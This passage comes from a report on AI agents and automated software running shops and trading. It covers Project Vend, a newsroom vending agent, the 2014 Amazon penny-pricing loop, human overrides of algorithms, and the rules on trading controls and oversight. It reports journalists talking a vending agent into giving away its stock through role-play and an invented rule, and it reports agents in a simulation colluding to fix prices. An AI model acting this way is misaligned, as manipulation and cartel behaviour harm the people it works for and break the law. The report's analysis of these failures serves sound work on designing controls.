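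Jiang and colleagues also found the bullwhip effect in every team made up of a single type of agent, with order variance increasing by 74 to 82 percent. Models built for longer reasoning had lower costs and smaller swings overall, but the percentage increase along the chain was nearly the same. All three studies therefore found that a capable model can still amplify orders. Their shared weakness is that they tested models from 2025 or earlier.

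In one group of human players in the same paper, the average order variance was 8,434 but the median was only about 20, so a few erratic players produced nearly all of the average. The agents' medians were between 12 and 23, which makes a typical agent only a little steadier than a typical person. The worst agents, however, were far less erratic than the worst people.

A simple rule that sets orders from recent demand, stock and incoming shipments showed no statistically significant bullwhip effect. Jiang and colleagues treat this as a weakness because they wanted to imitate human behaviour, but it is an advantage for a shop that only wants sensible orders.

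### A small shop in Anthropic's office

In 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs put an AI agent in charge of a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, while people did the physical work.

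Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that an AI agent running a shop found suppliers and reordered goods when stock ran low, but priced badly. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted them too, and the agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when the agent bought a large batch of cubes that it priced below what it had paid. It also turned down $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, and offered employees a 25 percent discount although they made up nearly all of its customers. According to AI Central's *AI Runs the Store*, the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800 in about a month.

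The agent's instructions, as quoted by Willison in *Project Vend*, gave the storage space as about 30 of each product and told the agent not to order "excessively larger than this". This limit was only a request to the model, and nothing prevented it from ordering 300. The limit also did not cover prices, where most of the trouble arose.

For a second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models and made several other changes. The agent could now always see what it had paid for each item, and it could collect payment before ordering special requests. Anthropic also instructed it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. It still could not pay suppliers, so a person had to check every purchase. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the report on this phase, says weeks with a loss largely disappeared.

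Anthropic considers the forced checks among the most effective changes, which is plausible because selling below cost had been an obvious mistake. But it is unclear how much each change contributed, because Anthropic made them together, with no unchanged shop for comparison, while the employees were getting tired of haggling.

A second agent acting as chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80 percent after it arrived, but it tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. Unlike discounts, these gave up all the revenue from a sale. It approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses, so it was a poor independent check.

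Customers could still talk the agents into strange deals. One employee proposed fixing the price of a large quantity of onions for January, and both agents agreed until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

A test in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where an AI agent ran a snack machine, went worse. According to Globes' *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*, a Hebrew version of the newspaper's account, the agent started with a budget of $1,000, and a person at first approved every order. Later it could make single purchases of up to $80 without approval. Nearly 70 journalists then tried to persuade it to lower its prices. One used more than 140 messages to convince it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and another cited an invented company rule. The agent gave away almost all its stock and lost more than $1,000.

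The $80 limit did nothing to prevent this loss, because the agent lost the money by selling too cheaply. The loss also exceeded the starting budget, so the budget evidently was not a hard limit.

### Candles, eggs and tinned tomatoes

Andon Labs has since tried a larger site, giving an agent called Luna a budget of $100,000 and a shop in San Francisco with a three-year lease in 2026, according to Ryan, in *Will AI Store Managers Be Better Than Human Ones?* Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. The main complaint, reported in Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026), was that it overstocked candles. A New York Times report in The Star, *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), also describes four copies of a book about mushrooms and a shop with no price tags. *When an AI Agent Opens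 a New Store* put the shop's revenue to date at $2,000.

At a café in Stockholm, another of the company's agents ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). A quantity limit might have stopped some of the candles, but 120 eggs is a normal order for a café that can cook them. A better check would be for staff to approve each product the first time the agent orders it. Repeat orders could then go through automatically, within a size limit.

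These shops are too few and too unusual to estimate a failure rate from, and Andon Labs chooses projects that will test its agents. There appear to be no independently reported results yet for AI agents in freight, customs or large-scale restocking.

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench 2, a simulated vending business that starts with $500. In a test described by Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, Claude Opus 4.6 ended with an average of just over $8,000 across only five runs, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro with just under $5,500. When several agents competed at one location, Claude arranged with the others to fix prices and raised the price of bottled water to $3. In the real world, such an agreement could expose the owner to prosecution, and a minimum price would not prevent the collusion.

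### Thousands of products for a penny

On Friday 12 December 2014, between 7pm and 8pm, the prices of thousands of products on Amazon's UK site fell to as little as £0.01. The sellers were independent businesses that used RepricerExpress, a tool that automatically adjusts prices to keep them competitive. *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (Smith, 2014) attributed the fault to a self-reinforcing loop.

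The technical details aren't public, but such a loop is easy to imagine. If two sellers' software each undercuts the other by 5 percent, a £20 game falls to a penny after about 150 price changes, long after a person would have stopped. Loops can also push prices up. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) mentions a textbook that reached $23 million. That error did less harm because hardly anyone buys a book at that price, while a penny price attracts many buyers.

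Martin Le Corre, who sold toys and games, had 1,600 orders by the end of the hour. "People were buying 10, 50, 100 copies of everything," he said in a report quoted by Digital Trends' *Christmas comes early for UK Amazon shoppers*. A customer of another seller bought 59 mobile phones for a penny each.

Amazon cancelled the "vast majority" of the purchases, according to Engadget's *Amazon UK glitch sells thousands of products for a penny* (2014). It could not cancel those it had marked as dispatched. MCV's *Amazon sellers hit by 1p sales glitch* reports that these orders included about £30,000 worth of stock from the seller with 1,600 orders, and that customers could keep the goods. The games retailer Go2Games told Channel 4 News that it had already shipped goods worth £10,990.78 (*Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch*, 2014).

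The wrong price led to a physical loss because every later step ran as usual. The site accepted the one-penny payment, the warehouse received a paid order, and staff or machines picked and shipped the goods. These steps checked only that the order was valid, not whether the price made sense. The three-way match in purchasing has a similar gap. The seller of the phones told reporters it was hard to get the largely automated delivery process stopped.

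RepricerExpress said in a statement reported by Bold (2014) that correcting the prices took a few more hours after the fault had ended. Amazon accepted no liability, and some sellers had already instructed lawyers, according to Manchester Digital's *Amazon sellers face financial uncertainty after 1p automated pricing glitch*.

The total loss is unknown. According to a copy of a Guardian report on News Sniffer, Le Corre told the paper that the fault could have cost him more than £100,000, but that estimate seems to include orders Amazon could still cancel. Smith put the largest losses at $30,000. Either sum would be serious for a family business two weeks before Christmas.

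### Caps on stock instead of single orders

An order cap is easy to set but easy to get wrong. The two repeat orders that caused buyer A's glut, in weeks 2 and 3, were for only 20 crates each, so a cap of 25 crates per order would have let both through. A cap on the inventory position would have worked better. If *C* is the most stock a shop should ever have on hand and on order together, less its unfilled orders, the software accepts a new order *q* only if

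$$q \le C - \text{inventory position}$$

This is much like the check that Knight's router lacked, because it counts what is already on the way. With *C* at 60 crates, the software would accept A's second order of 20 but cut the third to 10, and her stock would peak at 30 crates instead of 40. With *C* at 50, she would have no glut.

A tight cap causes shortages if demand really grows. If the shop's sales doubled permanently, it would need an inventory position of 80 crates, and a cap of 60 would leave its shelves empty. Someone therefore has to be able to raise the cap quickly. An increase for a festival or promotion should expire afterwards so that it isn't forgotten, as Citigroup's crisis threshold was for two years.

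### Price floors that include discounts

A price floor blocks any sale below a set amount. If an item costs the seller *c*, delivery costs *s* and the marketplace keeps a share *f* of the price, the seller breaks even at

$$p_{\min} = \frac{c + s}{1 - f}$$

If a game costs the seller £20, delivery costs £3 and the fee is 15 percent of the sale price, the lowest price that covers these costs is £27.06. A price of one penny would fail a check against this floor, whatever caused the error.

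A price floor has to apply to what the customer actually pays. In Anthropic's shop, an agent with a floor on its list prices could still have given away its profit through discount codes, store credit and refunds. The checkout system should enforce the floor, because a fault in the repricing tool could disable a floor inside that tool. If an item's cost is missing, the system should refuse the sale instead of treating the cost as zero.

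Shops sometimes sell below cost on purpose, for instance to clear old stock or food that is about to spoil. A person can approve a lower price floor for those items, with an end date and a maximum quantity. A limit of two per customer would also have reduced the order for 59 phones to two.

A seller can limit the total loss from errors that get past the floor. Suppose the checkout pauses all sales once it has accepted orders that lose £200 in total. At a loss of £20 a sale and 1,600 sales an hour, it would stop after ten orders, in less than half a minute.

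### Holding an order before it ships

The sellers' prices in 2014 were wrong for only an hour, but the sellers had too little time to stop the parcels. A hold of a few hours between payment and picking would have let them cancel nearly all the orders at almost no cost. Holding every order would annoy customers who pay for fast delivery, so the hold should apply only to unusual orders, such as those for an item whose price has fallen by more than half that day.

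Held orders should stay on hold until someone approves them, even if this delays some genuine orders. The fault occurred on a Friday evening, when the owner of a small shop may not be looking at a screen. If the software releases held orders automatically after two hours, they may ship before anyone has seen them.

Delaying an agent's purchases from suppliers can lead to larger and duplicate orders. In the crate example, one extra week of waiting forces buyer B to raise her target from 50 to 60 crates and gives buyer A more time to order the same missing crates again. A routine weekly review could therefore worsen the problem it is meant to solve. Checking unusual orders within hours avoids this.

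### Comparing the agent with a simple rule

A firm can calculate the order buyer B would place for each product and hold the agent's order if it differs too much. In week 2 of the example, an agent that behaved like buyer A would order 20 crates, while buyer B's rule gives 10. The firm would see the difference that week, two weeks before the surplus starts to arrive and four weeks before the glut peaks.

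The agent may have a good reason to order more beer than the rule does. For example, it might have read about an upcoming street party, which the rule can't take into account. The firm could require the agent to give its reason and the number of extra crates, so that a person has something specific to check. The reviewer would still have to confirm that the party is real, since a supplier could post a false announcement to sell more beer.

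The rule can't catch errors in the data it shares with the agent. If the stock system shows 5 crates when there are 50 in the back room, both will order too many, and only a physical count will reveal the mistake. The rule also needs a sensible target, which someone has to update as sales change.

Running both side by side would also show whether the agent is worth having. After a few months, the firm could compare what the rule's orders would have cost in storage and lost sales with the agent's results, including its worst weeks. If the agent saves nothing, the firm can order by the rule and use the agent only to flag events that the rule doesn't account for.

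## Managers who override algorithms in shops and warehouses

Many retailers and warehouses let software recommend what to stock or charge and leave the decision to a person. That person may know something the software doesn't, or may just prefer the old way of working. Most of the evidence on human overrides comes from field experiments and company records involving conventional software, though a 2026 classroom experiment included a language model.

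### Car parts the buyers refused to drop

At a US car parts retailer, software recommended removing parts that sold too slowly to justify their shelf space. It used local car registrations, the weather and each part's sales history. The buyers who chose the stores' stock rejected more than half of the recommendations.

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) tested whether the buyers were right to override the software. For 12 months, some stores followed the buyers' overrides while others, chosen at random, followed the software. The trial covered more than 30,000 products, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* Overall, the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent.

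For new products, however, they raised it by more than 23 percent. A new part has little sales history, so the software can't easily distinguish a failure from a slow start. The buyers could ask their suppliers, the manufacturers, who see demand before the retailer does because dealers order parts directly from them to repair cars under warranty. In interviews, the researchers learned that buyers and suppliers talked about demand all the time.

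The overall result was negative because the vast majority of the parts were older products. Suppose the software alone would earn the retailer $100 million, of which new products bring in $5 million. With the two measured effects, profits in millions of dollars would be:

| Policy | New products | Older products | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the software everywhere | 5.00 | 95.00 | 100.00 |
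| Follow every override | 6.15 | 88.08 | 94.23 |
| Follow overrides on new products only | 6.15 | 95.00 | 101.15 |

The $5 million is an assumption, but the last policy is best whatever the share of new products. Kesavan and Kushwaha themselves suggest letting buyers choose which products the company carries and letting the algorithm distribute them among the stores. This would use what buyers hear from suppliers without asking them to judge every part in every store.

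The size of a change is another clue to whether it contains information. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of demand forecasts at four supply-chain companies, which found that small human adjustments tended to make the forecasts less accurate and large ones tended to improve them. A planner who doubles a forecast probably has a reason, such as a promotion, whereas one who changes 100 to 104 may only be tinkering. Still, a firm shouldn't accept every large change automatically, because some may be typing errors.

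### Boxes that were too small to pack

Some overrides show that a recommendation doesn't work in practice. At Alibaba's warehouses, software told packers which items to put in which box, and in what order. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8 percent of packages and that this slowed packing.

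Sometimes the packer had information the software lacked and so had a better solution. In other cases, which the researchers call complexity deviations, the packer couldn't follow the instructions exactly or didn't want to. For example, eight items may in theory fit into a small box, but only if the packer turns each one to a precise angle. A packer who tries this and fails has to fetch a larger box and start again.

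Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict which packages packers would move to a larger box, then changed the instructions for those packages in advance. They randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the old one. Among the packages the model had targeted, the share moved to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 percent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 percent.

Alibaba got this improvement by changing the instructions, without pressing packers to obey them. Larger boxes use more cardboard and take up more room in a van, so the time saved has to be worth more than the extra space. Packers also still moved nearly a quarter of the targeted packages.

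### Unsold coats at Zara

The fashion retailer Zara used software that recommended price cuts during its clearance sales. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the software raised clearance revenue by 5.8 percent. Zara then introduced it elsewhere but let country managers set the final prices. Their bonuses grew with revenue, so the company expected them to follow the recommendations.

Many managers setting Zara's sale prices did not follow the software's recommendations. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca examined the winter sale of 2010, which covered 56 countries. Managers followed the software's price in 61.0 percent of decisions where Zara owned the stores and in 46.4 percent where a franchise did. They often cut prices that the software recommended leaving unchanged.

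The managers' old reports had shown how many weeks the remaining stock would last, and managers usually cut a price if the stock would outlast the sale. This empties the racks but can reduce revenue. Suppose a shop has 100 coats. It can sell 70 at €40 and take €2,800, or sell all 100 at €25 and take €2,500. A manager who keeps the price at €40 can see the 30 unsold coats but not the €300 that the lower price would have lost.

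The data fit this explanation. In countries with Zara's own stores, each additional week the stock would last made a manager 0.9 percentage points more likely to reject the recommended price. Managers of Zara's own stores also overrode the software more often when they had more prices to set, perhaps because they fell back on the old method. Franchise managers overrode it slightly less often when they had more to set.

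In 2011 Zara began to show managers their clearance revenue as a percentage of the stock's value at regular prices. If the coats normally cost €50, the shop's figure would be 56% at the higher sale price and 50% at the lower one. The new figure had no clear effect on compliance. A year later Zara added the manager's own result from the same week of the previous year, and franchise compliance rose by about 9.5 percentage points compared with Zara's own stores. A manager can't tell whether 56% is good without a comparison, such as 52% a year earlier.

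The evidence for this effect is weaker than evidence from a randomised trial, because Zara changed the screens in every country at once. The researchers used Zara's own stores as the comparison group, although managers at those stores had helped to design the changes. Compliance rose by 15.3 points among the franchise managers who had complied least and fell by 4.7 points among those who had complied most. Part of that pattern may be chance, since an unusually low or high score tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

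Higher compliance is useful only if the software's prices are better than the manager's, and the pilot suggests they were. IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* adds that managers who deviated more often from the software's prices earned less revenue. But poor sales could also have caused the deviations, by leaving managers with more stock to clear.

### Store owners who wanted less stock

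An override can also reflect someone else's interests. Choi, Forker and colleagues studied a car-parts retailer whose software chose the stock for thousands of stores, some independently owned (*How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, FM Magazine). Neither they nor Kesavan and Kushwaha name the retailer, so the two studies may describe the same company.

In the one product category the researchers examined, managers overrode 48 percent of the recommendations. The researchers estimate that managers were probably wrong to override in 38 percent of all decisions, or about four in five overrides. In another 10 percent of decisions, managers accepted a recommendation they could have improved.

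Managers did better when a product was new or its demand was volatile, but they were barely more likely to override the algorithm for those products. The odds of an override were 10 percent higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one, which raises a starting rate of 48 percent to only about 50 percent.

Managers overrode the software about equally often for independent stores and for the company's own. But 37 percent of the overrides for independent stores reduced the stock, compared with 7 percent for company stores. These reductions often meant that an independent store didn't carry a part that would probably have sold. Managers told the researchers that independent owners were careful with cash and regarded the software as a sales ploy.

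The owners' suspicion is understandable, since an owner who has paid for a part bears the loss if nobody buys it. An owner short of cash may sensibly want fewer parts than a sales forecast suggests. The researchers mention selling on consignment, where the owner pays for a part only after a customer buys it. This would remove the owner's reason to pressure the manager, whereas banning overrides would not resolve the disagreement.

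### Amazon's staffing software

In July 2026 Business Insider reported that some Amazon warehouse managers were bypassing software that assigns workers to different areas. The software rechecks staffing about every three minutes and moves people from quiet areas to busy ones, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026).

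The managers said they had information the software lacked. El HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico* describes complaints that the software removed staff after brief dips in the number of packages, even though work could pick up again minutes later. One manager asked whether it took into account that a tall, heavy man was much better at chasing packages than a small colleague aged 67. Amazon could check the complaint about brief dips by counting in its own records how often volumes recovered soon after the software recommended a cut.

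But BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* reports that the managers most distrusted recommendations that seemed to threaten their own area's productivity. A manager who keeps two spare workers protects that area's results, while the area that needed them falls behind. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026) adds that, according to internal documents, some warehouses hid working hours by editing time records. This is worse than an open override, because any later forecast that uses those records starts from false data.

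Amazon's planners concluded that they needed to enforce the recommendations. "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026," they wrote in a document quoted in Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026). They also argued that nobody could measure an algorithm's accuracy without enforcing it. They were partly right, because a company can't tell how well recommendations would have worked if managers reject most of them. But a company that enforces every recommendation can't tell when managers would have done better. Enforcing recommendations only on randomly chosen shifts would let it compare the algorithm's decisions with the managers'.

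IT之家 reports that the planners also measured success by a drop in manual changes. Amazon could reach that target by blocking good overrides along with bad ones.

Amazon says the report's premise is wrong. A spokesperson said the company was testing the software at only a few US sites, managers still made the final decisions, and the comments came from a handful of managers early in the trial. Amazon also disputes a projected saving of $193 million a year, which it says came from hypothetical models. None of this shows whether the overrides made the warehouses faster or slower.

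### Ordering with advice from a language model

Baek and colleagues ran what they believe is the first controlled experiment on how people use inventory advice from a language model combined with a standard ordering formula. In a classroom, 69 participants played a game in which they managed inventory for three products, with demand taken from real data. Each person played once under each of three arrangements, with arrangements and products paired at random.

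The formula recommended an order based on past demand. The language model could revise this using the product description and the date, and it explained its reasoning. Scores rise with profit:

| Who made the decision | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person, after seeing the formula's order | 0.466 |
| Language model, after seeing the formula's order | 0.482 |
| Language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
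| Person, after seeing the language model's order and reasons | 0.534 |

People improved on both kinds of advice, but they added less to the language model's, which was better to begin with. They raised its score by 0.052 and the formula's by 0.090. People who gave only occasional guidance did no better than the model alone. People in this role see the problem late and can't correct a particular order.

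The participants often helped when the model failed to detect that a shipment was lost. They had no private information about the shipment, so they helped by reasoning better from the same facts. Baek and colleagues estimate that at least 30 to 60 percent of people, depending on the product, did better with the AI than either they or the AI would have done alone.

That result is unusual. The researchers cite a review of many experiments in which teams of people and AI often failed to beat the better of the two working alone. The classroom setting may also have made human judgement look better than it would at work, because participants had only one product to think about and no store owner pressing them to order less. A buyer with 500 orders to approve in a morning would have little time to read the model's reasons.

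### Finding out which overrides pay

A firm can run a small version of the car-parts experiment on its own decisions. Whenever someone overrides the tool, the system should save the recommendation, the person's choice and a reason from a short list. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who use an algorithm, similarly recommends recording what the tool produced and how people used it. The firm should also save the direction of each change, because a count of overrides alone would have missed the owners' influence at the car-parts retailer.

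A log alone can't show which overrides were right, because the firm sees only the result of the choice it made. If a buyer keeps a part that the tool would have dropped, later sales show whether anyone wanted it. But if the buyer refuses to stock a part, nobody counts the customers who would have bought it, so the log makes cautious overrides look better than they are.

To make a fair comparison, the firm can follow a random half of the overrides and use the tool's recommendation for the others. For each reason *k*, the value of an override is

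$$V_k = \bar{y}_{k,\text{person}} - \bar{y}_{k,\text{tool}}$$

where *ȳ* is the average profit per decision. Suppose a chain collects 1,200 overrides, 400 for each reason, and follows the person in 200 of each 400:

| Reason given | Profit when the chain follows the person | Profit when it follows the tool | Value of the override |
|---|---|---|---|
| News from a supplier | $70 | $40 | +$30 |
| Too much stock already | $35 | $50 | −$15 |
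| Store owner's request | $30 | $55 | −$25 |

If the standard deviation of profit across decisions is $100, each value has a margin of error of about $20. The chain can therefore let buyers override the algorithm when they have news from suppliers, and it should stop accepting overrides based only on an owner's request. It doesn't yet know enough about overrides made because of "too much stock already", so it should keep testing them.

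Once buyers learn which reason gets their overrides accepted, they will be tempted to choose it every time. Asking for the supplier's name and the date of the conversation makes this harder, and a manager can check a few entries. Basing the rule on the age of the product is safer still, because the age is already in the system. But a buyer with real news about an old product would then need permission to act on it.

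Overrides can also lead to improvements in the tool. If many people reject the same kind of recommendation for the same reason, as Alibaba's packers did with tight boxes, changing the tool may help more than deciding each case separately.

### Errors too rare for a trial

These studies measured everyday results such as profit, revenue and packing time, so they can't show how much a human check is worth when it prevents a rare disaster. At a retailer with $100 million in annual profit, overrides that reduce profit by 5.77 percent cost $5.77 million a year. If those overrides also prevented one $60 million mistake every ten years, they would be worth slightly more than they cost. But a 12-month trial would have only about a 10 percent chance of including such a mistake, so the overrides would probably look like a waste of money.

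The retailer can keep this protection without accepting every override. It can stop buyers from keeping slow-selling parts on the shelf and still let them halt an order for 100,000 wiper blades. The random trial should exclude requests to halt an order, because ignoring half of them would be too risky.

The firm also cannot assume that people will notice a disastrous order. The Citigroup trader dismissed hundreds of warnings with a single click, and a buyer who can no longer change routine recommendations may stop reading them. The firm can test this by occasionally inserting an absurd recommendation, such as 4,000 wiper blades for a store that sells 40 a year, and counting how many buyers catch it. The ordering system has to block these planted orders automatically so that any the buyers miss never reach a supplier.

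## Rules on limits, stop controls and human supervision

Retailers can decide which orders their software should block, but US and European law require brokers to run certain checks before an order leaves the firm, because a bad order on an exchange can move prices for everyone else. Regulators also published a lot of guidance on AI agents in 2026, nearly all of it voluntary. These laws and guidelines describe what firms are supposed to do, so they are weaker evidence than tests of whether the controls work.

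### What a US broker has to block

The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) in 2010. It applies to brokers that can send orders to an exchange or to an alternative trading system, a private venue that matches buyers and sellers. These brokers must have automatic controls that block any order that would put a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders that have an unreasonable price or size or that look like duplicates.

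The broker must generally keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, so it can't leave them to a hedge fund that trades through it. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply.

The rule requires "reasonably designed" controls but leaves each broker to choose the figures for its limits, so a broker can have every required type of limit and still set one far too high. The rule also doesn't mention a kill switch, though a broker that couldn't stop a faulty system would find it hard to defend its controls as reasonable.

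Orders from AI agents are not exempt, nor are orders that a person has approved. The duty falls on the broker with access to the exchange, which may not be the company whose app the customer uses, since some retail brokers pass their orders to another firm.

The rule does much less to protect customers from their own agents, because a broker's controls can check whether a customer is able to pay but not whether the customer wanted the shares. For example, the agent that misunderstood an instruction bought $100 of the fictional stock ROAR 26 times. If the customer had $2,600 in the account, no order would exceed a credit limit, and purchases 15 minutes apart would probably not count as duplicates.

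### Testing, alerts and a stop button in Europe

The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 is more detailed. It binds investment firms that trade by algorithm and covers their trading software from the first test to the yearly review.

| | US Market Access Rule | EU algorithmic trading standard |
|---|---|---|
| Limits before an order leaves | Credit or capital, price, size, duplicates | Price, order value, order volume, number of messages |
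| Kill switch | Not mentioned | Must be able to cancel all open orders immediately |
| Monitoring | Surveillance staff receive trade reports immediately | Staff monitor in real time, with alerts within five seconds |
| Testing | No specific tests | Before first use and before any substantial update |
| Yearly duty | Review and chief executive's certificate | Self-assessment, with a report that senior management approves |
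| Human approval of every order | Not required | Not required |

In the EU, both the trader in charge of an algorithm and a separate risk function must monitor its trading. The standard therefore requires people to supervise the algorithm but not to approve each trade.

If a pre-trade control blocks an order, the firm may override the block only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk function must verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it. This is a much stronger check than a pop-up that the trader can dismiss alone, but it applies only to orders that a control has blocked.

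As part of the yearly assessment, firms stress-test their systems with twice the highest number of messages they handled in the previous six months. This shows whether the systems can cope with the load, but it would not reveal that an agent misreads its instructions, which can happen even with a single order.

Britain kept a copy of the standard when it left the EU. The two versions can now change separately, so a firm that trades from both London and Paris has to check both.

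### US model-risk guidance leaves out AI agents

Banks also have guidance on the models behind their decisions. From 2011 the main US text was the Federal Reserve letter SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the new letter, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

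Generative and agentic AI are outside its scope because, in the agencies' view, they are new and changing quickly. If a large bank used the kinds of tools described in earlier sections, the definition would appear to sort them like this:

| Tool | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Value-at-risk model | Yes | Uses statistics to estimate losses |
| Machine-learning forecast of prices | Yes | AI, but neither generative nor agentic |
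| Spreadsheet that adds up invoices | No | Simple arithmetic |
| Router that follows fixed rules | No | No statistical, economic or financial theory behind it |
| AI agent that places orders or edits workbooks | No | Excluded by name |

If an agent builds a value-at-risk workbook, the workbook presumably still counts as a model, since the definition depends on what the calculation does and not on who wrote it. The bank would then have guidance on validating the workbook but none on validating the agent that may later edit it.

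Commentators disagree about what the exclusion means. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that it leaves bankers to sort out agentic AI by themselves. Another American Banker opinion piece, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that the technology is changing too fast for a fixed framework and that banks still have to govern it. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads the text similarly. A footnote in the letter supports this reading because it directs banks to use their general risk-management practices to choose controls for any tool the guidance leaves out.

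The exclusion has limited legal effect, because the guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. Supervisors can still act against unsafe or unsound practices, whatever software the bank used. But banks lack practical advice, for example on how to validate a tool that gives different answers to the same question. The US agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, which regulates US national banks.

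British guidance for banks, as written, has no such gap. In *AI in Trading* (2026), the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body that writes voluntary standards, describes both the British principles and the US guidance, SR 11-7, as applying equally to AI and older models. Its description of SR 11-7 was out of date two months after publication.

FMSB also wants validation to show, at a minimum, that a model's outputs are reproducible under equivalent conditions. Many large language models would fail this test if it were applied literally. A bank could instead run the same request 1,000 times and require every order to stay within its limits and, say, 990 to fall within 5 percent of the usual quantity. Someone would still have to decide whether the other ten orders are acceptable.

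### FINRA's seven risks

FINRA's guidance for US brokers does cover agents. Ruppert lists seven risks. The examples and controls below are illustrations, not FINRA's own:

| Risk on FINRA's list | Example on a trading desk | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Acting without human approval | Sends a $5 million order overnight | Approval above a set value |
| Exceeding its authority | Buys options when asked to rebalance shares | Permission to trade shares only |
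| Steps that are hard to trace | Nobody can tell where a quantity came from | A saved record of each step |
| Mishandling sensitive data | Puts a client's order into a web search | No outside connections |
| Lack of specialist knowledge | Mistakes a share split for a crash | Test cases written by traders |
| Badly designed rewards | Trades constantly because its score ignores fees | Score profit after costs |
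| Bias, hallucination and privacy problems | Invents a dividend | Comparison with official data |

An agent can misread accurate data. For example, when a company splits each share into two, the price halves but investors lose nothing. An agent that doesn't account for the split registers a 50 percent fall and may sell everything.

Order limits help mainly with the first two risks. They might reduce the damage from an invented dividend or a misread split, but they do not keep a client's order details out of a web search. A broker that relies only on its existing trading controls would leave much of the list uncovered.

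FINRA (2025) states that its yearly oversight report creates no new requirements for brokers, and that firms need not adopt any practice in it that goes beyond existing rules. Those rules, including the duty of a broker to supervise its business, still apply when it uses AI.

### More supervision for riskier uses

International bodies have mostly tried to match the amount of human supervision to the risk. In May 2026 IOSCO, the global association of securities regulators, published a toolkit for supervising AI. The toolkit is meant for regulators and is neither binding nor prescriptive, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report Supervisory Toolkit for AI use in Capital Markets* (2026).

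IOSCO's toolkit has four levels of human oversight, according to *What IOSCO's new AI supervisory toolkit means for regulated trading firms*, a summary by ipushpull, which sells software to trading firms. The levels are human in control (a person makes the decisions), human in the loop, human on the loop and human out of the loop. Supervisors are supposed to work out which level describes a firm's use of AI.

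Whether a person is "on the loop" or "out of the loop" can depend on the time of day. A private investor who gets a notification of each trade is on the loop at noon but closer to out of the loop at 3am, when they are probably asleep. A supervisor would learn more by asking how quickly someone could stop the agent when it is least supervised than by reading the firm's description of its oversight.

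In June the Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2026), which coordinates the work of financial regulators across countries, proposed a "menu" of 12 practices to help firms use AI responsibly. The draft included human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above certain thresholds, according to TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026). The draft also suggested that firms could adapt their staff controls and treat AI agents as "synthetic employees".

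The FSB strengthened its advice on agents in the final version, published on 15 October. It now advises firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, and to supervise riskier uses more intensively, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The level of supervision also depends on the agent's autonomy and complexity and on how well people can explain its behaviour, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026).

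The FSB dropped the comparison with employees and now warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. This was a sensible change. A manager who sees a new trader handle 50 orders well can reasonably expect the 51st to go well, because the trader understands what the job is for. An agent may handle the same 50 orders well and then fail on one with slightly different wording.

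The final report also notes that an agent's behaviour can change when it gets new tools or prompts, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). European trading firms have to test an algorithm before any substantial update, but it may be hard to tell which updates are substantial when changing one sentence in a prompt could alter every order. A firm could run a fixed set of test requests after every change to the prompt, the tools or the model, and treat the change as substantial if the resulting orders differ by more than a set amount.

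The FSB's practices are voluntary, but *The FSB's Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption*, a law firm commentary published on Mondaq, predicts that they will influence how supervisors work. A bank that ignores them may have to explain why to supervisors after a loss.

### Can a person approve every action?

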